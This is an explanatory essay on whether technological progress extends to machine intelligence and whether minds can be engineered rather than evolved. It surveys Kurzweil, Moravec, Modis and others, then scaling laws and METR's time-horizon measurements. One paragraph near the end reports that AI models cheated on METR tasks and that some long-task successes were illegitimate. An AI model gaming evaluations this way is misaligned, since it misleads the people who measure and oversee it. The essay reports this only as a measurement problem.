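# Whether technological progress extends to intelligence, and whether minds can be engineered rather than evolved

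## The two claims and the positions on them

The price of a calculation has fallen exponentially, or faster, for over a hundred years. Some technologists, most famously the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expect machine intelligence to follow the same kind of curve. A separate dispute is about how anyone could make an intelligent machine at all. Engineers normally work from a plan, but evolution produced the human mind without one, and whether a mind can be specified in a plan is an open question.

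The trend claim is that the exponential improvement of technology extends to intelligence. The engineering claim is that people can make a mind by design, without an evolutionary process. An evolutionary process here means repeated copying with variation, in which the variants that do better leave more copies.

Neither claim implies the other, though people often assert them together. Engineers might run ever larger evolutionary searches on ever cheaper computers and get programs that doubled in ability every year, although nobody could have written one by hand. The trend claim would then be true and the engineering claim false. If AI research instead stood still for a century and then one person designed a working mind part by part, the engineering claim would be true despite the lack of any trend.

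### Four positions

Each combination of positions has people who hold it or come close to it. The statistician I. J. Good accepted both claims in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so would set off what he called an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010) gives the argument its standard philosophical form in *The Singularity*.

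The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson accepts the trend in computing power but doubts that minds can be designed. In *Moonshots @ Vision Weekend USA 2025* (2025), he said he had shown Kurzweil's chart of computation per dollar in every talk for over twenty years, and he called the curve the substrate of AI's future. In an earlier talk, Stanford eCorner's *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009), he argued that wars and recessions had not affected it. His essay for MIT Technology Review, *Technology Design or Evolution?* (2006), grants that designed systems are predictable and easy to control, but objects that they break easily and had so far solved only simple problems. He wrote that evolution is the only process known to have produced complexity greater than that of its antecedents. The drawback is that nobody understands the inner workings of what evolves, as with a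 sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis evolved. Jurvetson left open whether engineers could combine design and evolution.

*Evolving our way to artificial intelligence* (Hintze, 2016) denies the engineering claim. Hintze, who evolves digital brains, argues that "we can't engineer what we can't define", and that nobody can define human-level cognition. But evolving digital brains also requires some way to decide which ones reproduce, so the missing definition still matters unless survival in some artificial environment is a good enough substitute for it.

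The physicist David Deutsch disagrees with Jurvetson on both claims. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be possible, because a brain is a physical object and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object to any level of detail. Yet he saw no progress at all towards AGI in six decades. He thought that perhaps a single idea was missing, since whatever humans have and apes lack must fit into the relatively tiny number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. The emulation argument shows that a suitable program exists but gives no method for finding one, and evolution found the human version. Deutsch's assessment of progress dates from the year neural networks took over the ImageNet competition, which Jurvetson treats as the start of the present boom. In a recorded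 talk, Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, he maintains that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. That protects his position but makes it hard to say what evidence from AI could count against it.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument commits him to rejecting both claims. In 1961 he used Gödel's theorem in logic to argue that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. If he is right, nobody can engineer a machine equal to a human mind, and machine ability must level off somewhere below that of humans. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose are often grouped with Lucas, but Chalmers points out that their views are less restrictive. Dreyfus denies that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols, and Penrose denies that it runs an ordinary algorithm, but both allow that it may be some other kind of mechanism, in which case somebody might build another one.

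### What "mind" may mean

Part of the disagreement is about what "mind" means. It may mean competence, which is doing tasks well; understanding, in the sense of having thoughts that are about something (philosophers call this intentionality); or conscious experience, such as what it feels like to see red or be in pain. A chess program is plainly competent at chess, but greater playing strength wouldn't settle whether anything inside it is about bishops or whether it feels anything when it loses.

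Chalmers deals with this by stipulating that, for his argument, intelligence is only a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave. This lets him set aside the objections of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that even a successful emulation of a brain need not have a mind. Searle and Block can accept that a machine might pass every test, because their objections are about understanding. Lucas cannot accept this, because his argument is about what a machine is able to do.

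An argument can also apply to all three senses. Masley (2026), in *The unlearned lessons of evolution*, observes that many people who accept unguided evolution still talk as if "real" understanding could not come from the interaction of physical parts. If an unguided process built the human mind from such parts in small steps, then understanding and experience require nothing beyond those parts. Someone who accepts this may still reject the engineering claim, because physical parts could be enough to make a mind even if no designer could work out how to arrange them.

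The trend claim is about competence, because nobody has a scale on which understanding or experience could double. The engineering claim can be made about competence, understanding or experience, and it could well be true of competence but false of experience.

### Three kinds of growth

Competence also needs a scale, because "twice as intelligent" means nothing until someone says what to count. Kurzweil's chart plots computation per dollar, which is at best an input to intelligence. Chalmers assumes a measure that gives every system a number, and admits that one might dispute it. Given such a number, the possible shapes of growth are easy to tell apart in theory.

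Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year equals 2^t after t years, so it reaches 1,024 after ten years. It becomes very large but is finite at every date. The same is true even of the "double exponential" that Jurvetson now sees in the computing data, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

Unlike exponential growth, hyperbolic growth goes to infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, the next half a year, and the next a quarter. The doubling times 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The formula 2/(2 − t) describes this growth and has no value at t = 2. Logistic growth starts out like exponential growth and then levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 and the same starting value of 1, its formula is 1,000/(1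 + 999 × 2^−t).

| Years | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | no finite value |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | – |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | – |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | – |

After five years the exponential and the logistic curve differ by 3 per cent, which is less than the noise in most measurements. Someone with only those five years of data cannot tell which curve the data follow, and needs independent evidence about where the ceiling lies.

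The hyperbolic case comes from a thought experiment that Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In it, computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AI systems design them. After the first doubling the designers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible, but adds that the physical limit probably lies far above human thought.

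Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, for example, disputes only how fast machine intelligence could grow. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. One of his cases is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model, a hyperbola fitted to the population record, implied an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad also shows that exponential growth can be slow or fast, depending on the doubling time. A thousandfold gain takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, but only twenty years at one doubling every two years. The trend claim requires only exponential growth, so refuting hyperbolic growth does not refute it, but its defenders would still have to address the possibility that growth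 is logistic and eventually levels off.

### Design, learning and evolution

The engineering claim depends on a contrast between design and evolution, and most present AI systems fall between the two. Asking who or what specifies a system's parts helps to place it.

In design, a person specifies the parts. Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, gives the example of a car, where every part has a purpose that the engineer could explain, given enough time. In evolution, variants arise, some leave more copies than others, and the parts are whatever the surviving line has accumulated. Wheat and horses are also technology in Ruby's broad sense, because people shaped them to their needs, although nobody specified their parts.

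Learning, as AI engineers use it, falls between engineering a mind and evolving one. The engineer lays out a network of simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights, supplies examples, and chooses a measure of error. An automatic procedure, usually gradient descent, then sets the weights. A network with a single weight w shows how gradient descent works. Suppose the network multiplies its input by w, the input is 2, and the correct output is 6. With w = 1 the network outputs 2, and the error, taken as the squared difference, is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error as −16, so raising w slightly will lower the error. The procedure raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, here 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the error 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07, and further steps bring w as close to 3 as anyone could want, without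 the engineer entering that value.

Training a large language model repeats this for hundreds of billions of weights at once, averaging each slope over many examples. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation for a New Design Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a problem this averaging can cause. If some examples push a weight up and others push it down, the average slope can reach zero. The weight then stops changing, even though the slopes for individual examples are not zero.

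An evolutionary procedure could have found the same 3 without using any slope. It would make twenty copies of the network with w altered at random, discard the worse half, copy the rest with new alterations, and repeat. Both methods are forms of search, meaning that they automatically try or adjust candidates against a score, and they can reach similar results. *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025) applied both to a network of molecules that bind in pairs, which had to classify chemical mixtures. The two methods performed comparably across mixtures and noise levels, with a slight advantage for gradient descent. The system is very small, so the result may not carry over to anything like a mind.

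Some researchers go further and read gradient descent as a form of selection. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation, in which the gradient amplifies useful patterns and weakens the rest. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) makes the same comparison but notes a limit to it. Once a network has adapted, a gradient in a new direction affects all of it, so new variation disrupts what the network has already learned. A plainer objection is that gradient descent works on one network, makes no copies, and computes the direction of each change, so it is not an evolutionary process as defined above.

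Whether present systems support the engineering claim depends a good deal on the definitions chosen. Jeffrey, in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*, reports that Josh Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, sees language models as grown rather than built. Jurvetson, in an essay for MIT Technology Review, lists the training of neural networks among the imitations of evolution, and on that reading every capable language model is evidence against the engineering claim. Under the definitions used here, such a model satisfies half of the claim, because no evolutionary process set its weights, but nobody deliberately designed them either. People designed the layout, the training data and the measure of error.

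### Butler and Turing

The idea that machines evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the writer Samuel Butler under the name Cellarius. Butler traced a "mechanical kingdom" from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern, and suggested that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. He concluded that people were creating their own successors and proposed, probably as a joke, destroying every machine at once. Each machine in Butler's kingdom has a designer, but its lineage evolves, so a watch can be a product of both engineering and evolution. Butler also noticed that machines still depended on people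 to reproduce them. A recent paper by the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and others also focuses on what controls reproduction, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. It distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which developers decide which AI systems get copied, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which copying depends on the systems' own success at spreading.

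Alan Turing brought evolution into the practical question of how to build a thinking machine. *Digital Genesis* (2015) traces the idea to his research report of 1948, and Turing (1950) set it out in full. He first estimated how long it would take to write the program directly. He guessed that a program able to converse competently would need no more than about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people could therefore write it in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's mind would contain little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets".

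Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it.

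*Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) contrasts the later field's "intelligent design of intelligence" with Turing's assumption that machine intelligence would evolve spontaneously. This seems to overstate his distance from design, since he proposed that an experimenter diagnose faults and choose the mutations. But he did not want the designer to specify the finished mind. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), he thought it was a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form chosen in advance. He expected a learning machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. He had taught one child machine a few things, but he said his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

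## Computing trends and measured machine ability

The price of computation is the longest record relevant to the claim that technological progress extends to intelligence, and Kurzweil used it to make the best-known argument for that claim. He argued that cheaper computation would lead to machines with the raw power of a brain, and that those machines would lead to intelligence. A century of prices supports the first step, but the second requires evidence about machine ability. For a long time that evidence was little more than chess ratings. It now includes attempts to measure how much work AI systems can do.

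### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, calculated the computing speed that $1,000 in constant dollars would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Kurzweil's points curved upwards because the doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to one year by the time he wrote. The roboticist Hans Moravec had drawn a similar chart of 150 machines. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the computation available at a given cost rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, which means it doubled about every four years in the first period and every two in the second.

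Kurzweil explained the curve by feedback. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, so better tools yield better tools sooner. In his model, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(kt). He then lets spending on computation grow exponentially too, as e^(gt). The equation becomes dW/dt = k·e^(gt)·W, and its solution is W = W₀·exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], an exponential inside an exponential. (The solution that Kurzweil prints has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, which is slower. But his assumptions do give the double exponential he claims.)

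Nearly everything here depends on the assumption that twice as much computing produces new knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know. Economists who conclude that new ideas get harder to find would reject that assumption.

Kurzweil thought that each technology follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, growing exponentially for a time and then levelling off. He counted five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. He argued that when one technology reaches its limits another replaces it, so that over a long period the successive S-curves look like a single exponential. Four past transitions don't guarantee a fifth, but Kurzweil expected more because he believed that an evolutionary process draws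 on its own accumulated results and the variety around it, and that neither runs out the way food does for rabbits in a new habitat. He accepted that matter and energy set a limit, but he put it beyond this century.

Kurzweil meant the law to cover much more than computers. In his account, technology continues biological evolution, which took billions of years to produce the first cells, tens of millions to produce the body plans of the Cambrian period, and only hundreds of thousands to produce *Homo sapiens*. He estimated that the rate of progress now doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Doubling every decade would alone give about 14,800 years, but he adds that the acceleration is itself speeding up. It's hard to know what would confirm either number, because no one can measure a year of progress.

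Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He projected from his curve that $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains in about 2049. He called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level ability, since a machine also needs the right software. He thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan the brain and copy its design. He also mentioned training large neural networks and having them read the world's literature.

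### Moravec's estimate of the brain

Moravec used a different method to reach his figure for the brain. He started from the retina, which neuroscientists understand unusually well and which does a job that robot vision programs also do. About a million nerve fibres leave the human retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

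The weak part of Moravec's estimate is the scaling from retina to brain. He scales by volume, but scaling by his neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would multiply the retina's figure by only 1,000 and give 10^12. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his earlier comparison of switching operations in brains and circuits had also produced 10^12. Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's 10^14. His later *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) gives a range of 10^14 to 10^16 for a working recreation of all the brain's regions.

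Moravec found some support in chess for his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would reconcile the two figures, but he had no separate measurement of that efficiency.

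Kurzweil answered all such uncertainty by saying that errors of several orders of magnitude move the dates by only a few years. This is true if the doubling time is short enough. A factor of 200 is between seven and eight doublings, so an error that large moves a date by less than eight years at one doubling a year and by about fifteen at one every two years.

### Ceilings and selected examples

In *The Singularity Myth*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2006) argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, because all natural growth is logistic. He accuses Kurzweil of extending a straight line on logarithmic paper while criticising others for doing the same on ordinary paper. He also points out that the double exponentials appear only when Kurzweil divides performance by price, and that the ratio of two logistic curves need not keep rising that way.

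Modis's complaint about the data is harder to answer. Kurzweil's chart of evolutionary milestones, from the origin of the universe to the internet, uses fourteen lists that Modis collected. Modis says that he supplied the dates for one list and guessed another entirely, and that the other twelve influenced both. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen lists as a fifteenth source. The chart is perhaps evidence of what people remember as important, but not much more. The complaint doesn't affect the computing series, which records the prices and speeds of actual machines.

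Modis went on to estimate where the ceiling might be. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee" at which exponential growth becomes explosive. Modis replied that an exponential has no knee, since it grows by the same percentage everywhere and the bend moves whenever someone redraws the vertical axis. He then took the point at which people first notice an explosion and compared it with the eventual ceiling in three cases:

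- World population had reached 28 per cent of its ceiling in 1950, or 8 per cent if the explosion began in the seventeenth century.
- Cumulative oil production in the United States had reached about 10 per cent.
- The number of transistors on Intel's processors had reached about 3 per cent.

He concluded that less than a hundredfold increase remains after any knee in the curve. So if Kurzweil's curve held until 2045, supercomputers would level off below 10^25 operations per second, whereas Kurzweil expected 10^50 or more.

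This calculation uses a knee that Modis has just called subjective, and later data contradict two of his cases. Annual American crude oil production fell until 2008, but hydraulic fracturing then opened up new deposits, and production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. Modis also expected the number of transistors per chip to increase less than 32-fold from 2006. Intel's largest processor that year had 1.7 billion, while each half of Nvidia's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, has about 104 billion, roughly sixty times as many. Hydraulic fracturing restarted growth in oil production after an S-curve had seemed complete, much as Kurzweil says new methods do in computing. A ceiling surely exists, but a logistic fit is a poor way to find it.

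The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit his curves. Kurzweil answered, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, that extra points only made the trends clearer, and that no calculating device from 1901 could match one from 2001 on price and performance. His answer seems right about points within a series, but *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* criticizes his choice of series because he doesn't mention the many technologies that have broken his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s. Even if computer memory and internet hosts had followed the law perfectly, that wouldn't show whether intelligence improves as computer memory did or as airliners did.

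### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves place intelligence among the slower technologies. They accept that hardware may keep improving but argue that the software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition. In their view, breakthroughs in neuroscience come irregularly, and each level of understanding reveals more complexity below it, which demands more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories. They call this the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that understanding the brain's structure gets harder as scientists learn more.

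AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen and Greaves's argument premise by premise. The necessary software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and they hold that none of these will succeed by 2045. AI Impacts notes that they describe progress only qualitatively. Even slow progress could reach a distant goal by a given date, so their argument needs measurements of how fast progress is and how much remains, which they don't give.

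Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was attacking, which answered the objections that software lags behind hardware and that the brain is too complicated. His main answer about complexity is based on the human genome, which he puts at about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression. He infers that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain looks. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) covers an earlier dispute over this inference between Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers. Both agreed that nobody can reverse-engineer a brain from the genome alone. This weakens Kurzweil's reply to Allen and Greaves, because a short set of instructions may still be very hard to understand or find.

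Allen and Greaves said that without a deep understanding of cognition "we can't create the software", but events since then have gone against them on this point. Language models now write programs and converse competently, and their developers built them by training large networks, without deeply understanding either the human mind or the models. The brake may well operate in neuroscience, but it has held back the training of large networks much less than Allen and Greaves expected.

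### Kurzweil's dates in 2026

Enough time has passed to compare several of Kurzweil's forecasts with events.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's Blue Gene performs 10^15 calculations per second | 2005 | It reached about 3 × 10^14 in 2005; another IBM machine, Roadrunner, passed 10^15 in 2008 |
| A supercomputer matches one brain (2 × 10^16) | 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 passed this speed in 2013 |
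| Computers read text, "understanding and modeling" it | 2010s | Language models did this competently by about the end of the decade |
| Moore's law ends and three-dimensional circuits replace flat chips | 2019 | Transistor counts still rise; makers stack memory chips, but processors are still mostly flat silicon |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | about 2023 | Short by a factor of roughly 50 to 400 |
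| Scientists reverse-engineer the principles of several hundred brain regions | about 2026 | Not achieved |

The fifth row gives a range because speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card launched in 2022 at $1,599, performs at most about 83 trillion operations per second at ordinary precision and about 660 trillion at a low precision that is good enough for many neural networks. That is between 5 × 10^13 and 4 × 10^14 operations per second for $1,000. Moravec forecast 10^14 instructions per second in cheap machines in the 2020s, and he was about right if an instruction and an operation are roughly comparable.

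Kurzweil's forecast about machine reading, the more daring one in 2001, proved more accurate than his forecast about hardware prices. But the machines that fulfilled it did not copy the brain, the approach he thought most promising, and their arrival did not depend on the price of hardware that could match a brain. Moravec had assumed that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar computer to imitate one person. AI companies now spend far more than that on training because they can copy a trained model and serve millions of people with it. Moravec had described this arrangement too, with large computers "at the factory" doing the learning and cheap robots receiving copies of the result.

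### From computation to ability

More computing tends to bring more ability, and Moravec offered some of the earliest evidence of how much. In thirty years of computer vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complicated grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He thought 1,000 MIPS would give a robot a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS would let it pick out objects in clutter.

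Chess provides a longer record with a proper scale. In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, examined the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 per cent of the time. Felten found that the programs' ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, although hardware and algorithms had both improved exponentially. He argued that if designing better machines is like chess in this respect, intelligence at time T would grow only like T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

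Felten's conclusion depends on treating Elo, a logarithmic scale, as the natural measure of skill. The expected score of a player who leads by d points is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a draw counting as half a win, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. The same games therefore fit both linear growth in Elo and exponential growth in odds. Felten's point that each further step required multiplying the inputs holds on either scale.

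Later research on language models found the same pattern in a form that engineers could use for planning. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. The loss fell as a power of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, with an exponent of about −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent. By the same formula, halving the loss would take about a million times (2^20) the compute.

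Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They separated out a part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. When developers divide the compute well between model size and the amount of text, the removable part falls as compute grows, with an exponent of about −0.15. Each halving of that part therefore takes about ninety times the compute. Equal proportional gains still require multiplying the compute, but by a far smaller factor than under the 2020 law.

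Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. At that rate, the removable loss halves about every three years. But if the price-performance of AI chips doubles every two years, a dollar buys only about 1.4 times as much computing each year, so most of the growth has come from larger budgets and longer training runs. Kurzweil's model includes rising expenditure, but it assumes that expenditure can rise exponentially indefinitely. A company can triple its spending every year only until it runs short of investors or electricity, so training compute probably cannot keep growing at its recent pace for decades, even if chips continue to improve.

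The scaling laws have held up fairly well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, counts them among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. But they no longer describe every source of improvement, since developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and let them spend more computation on working out a reply. The laws also predict loss, not ability. A model with slightly lower loss may be able to finish a program that its predecessor could not, and no formula in either paper predicts when that will happen.

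### Measuring ability in hours

Ordinary benchmarks are not much use for measuring long trends. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading ones often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and scores stop rising. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, but about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so scores much above 93 per cent are out of reach without cheating. Someone who saw only MMLU scores might think that progress had stopped in 2024.

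METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, puts tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale, the time they take a person. It pays programmers to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, and one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. METR then fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model that finishes most half-hour tasks and fails most day-long ones has a horizon somewhere between the two.

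By this measure progress has been very fast. Lee gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR revised its tasks in January 2026, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, so the trend appears to depend less on the choice of tasks than the figures for individual models do.

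Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The doubling time was 129 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158. The file also gives an 80 per cent horizon, the task length at which a model should succeed four times out of five.

| Model | 50% horizon in hours (95% interval) | 80% horizon in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 (2.7–10.4) | 49 |
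| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 (3.3–13.6) | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 (5.3–60.6) | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 (3.9–11.6) | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 (3.1–12.8) | 54 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 (8.5–55.1) | about 186 |

Even the ranking of models depends on the success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro at a 50 per cent success rate but a shorter one at 80 per cent. The intervals overlap so much, however, that neither order is certain.

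The intervals are wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and when a model solves most of the hardest ones, METR can't tell where its ability ends. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks are hard to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a single human attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it.

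Cheating by models also makes their ability harder to measure. In June 2026 METR estimated about 11 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these numbers robust. It also found that at least 16 per cent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate, so the upper end of the trend may also be somewhat too high for other models.

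The data file had not been updated since May 2026, and it has no horizon for any of the newer leading models. The latest related measurement uses a different set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 without letting it write out its reasoning first, which is a severe handicap. It puts the model's 50 per cent horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that such horizons would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Progress seems to be years ahead of that forecast, although this suite is nearly saturated too.

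METR's measurements therefore can't be used to tell whether the trend continued through the second half of 2026. Forecasts also depend on the choice of trend line. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling time of 129 days gives week-long tasks (40 working hours) in the autumn of 2026 and month-long ones in the middle of 2027. Lee's more cautious doubling time of six or seven months puts the same milestones in 2027 and 2028. These tasks all have clear instructions and a checkable result. Lee points out that a month of real work usually involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the job was done well, so a system with a month-long horizon on METR's scale might not be able to do a month of ordinary work.

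### Points and doublings

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks in a single score. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. A system's expected score on a benchmark is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). Epoch chooses the values that best fit the published results. Because many systems have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no benchmark in common, and Epoch can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. The scale's zero point and unit are set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

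The best ECI score has risen roughly linearly, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially over the same period. According to Epoch's figures, the best score went from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The ECI rose by 8.5 points from OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, to Claude Opus 4.6. The time horizon rose from 121 minutes to 719, a factor of 5.9 or about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling corresponded to roughly 3.3 ECI points. The time horizon for o3 predates a correction that METR made in March 2026, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone allows any factor from about 2.6 to 30. Nobody can say whether the later model was six times as capable as the earlier one or a few per cent more capable. The percentage rise in the ECI would change if Epoch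 moved its zero point, just as a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a doubling in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit.

Whether the ECI and METR's time horizon show exponential growth depends partly on the scale each publisher chose. Adding 8.5 points to a system's ECI score, C, multiplies its odds of success on a benchmark by e^(8.5a), which is about 2.3 where the slope, a, is 0.1. If Epoch published e^C instead of C, its straight line would become an exponential, but no prediction about any test would change. METR could likewise publish the logarithm of its horizon and report linear progress.

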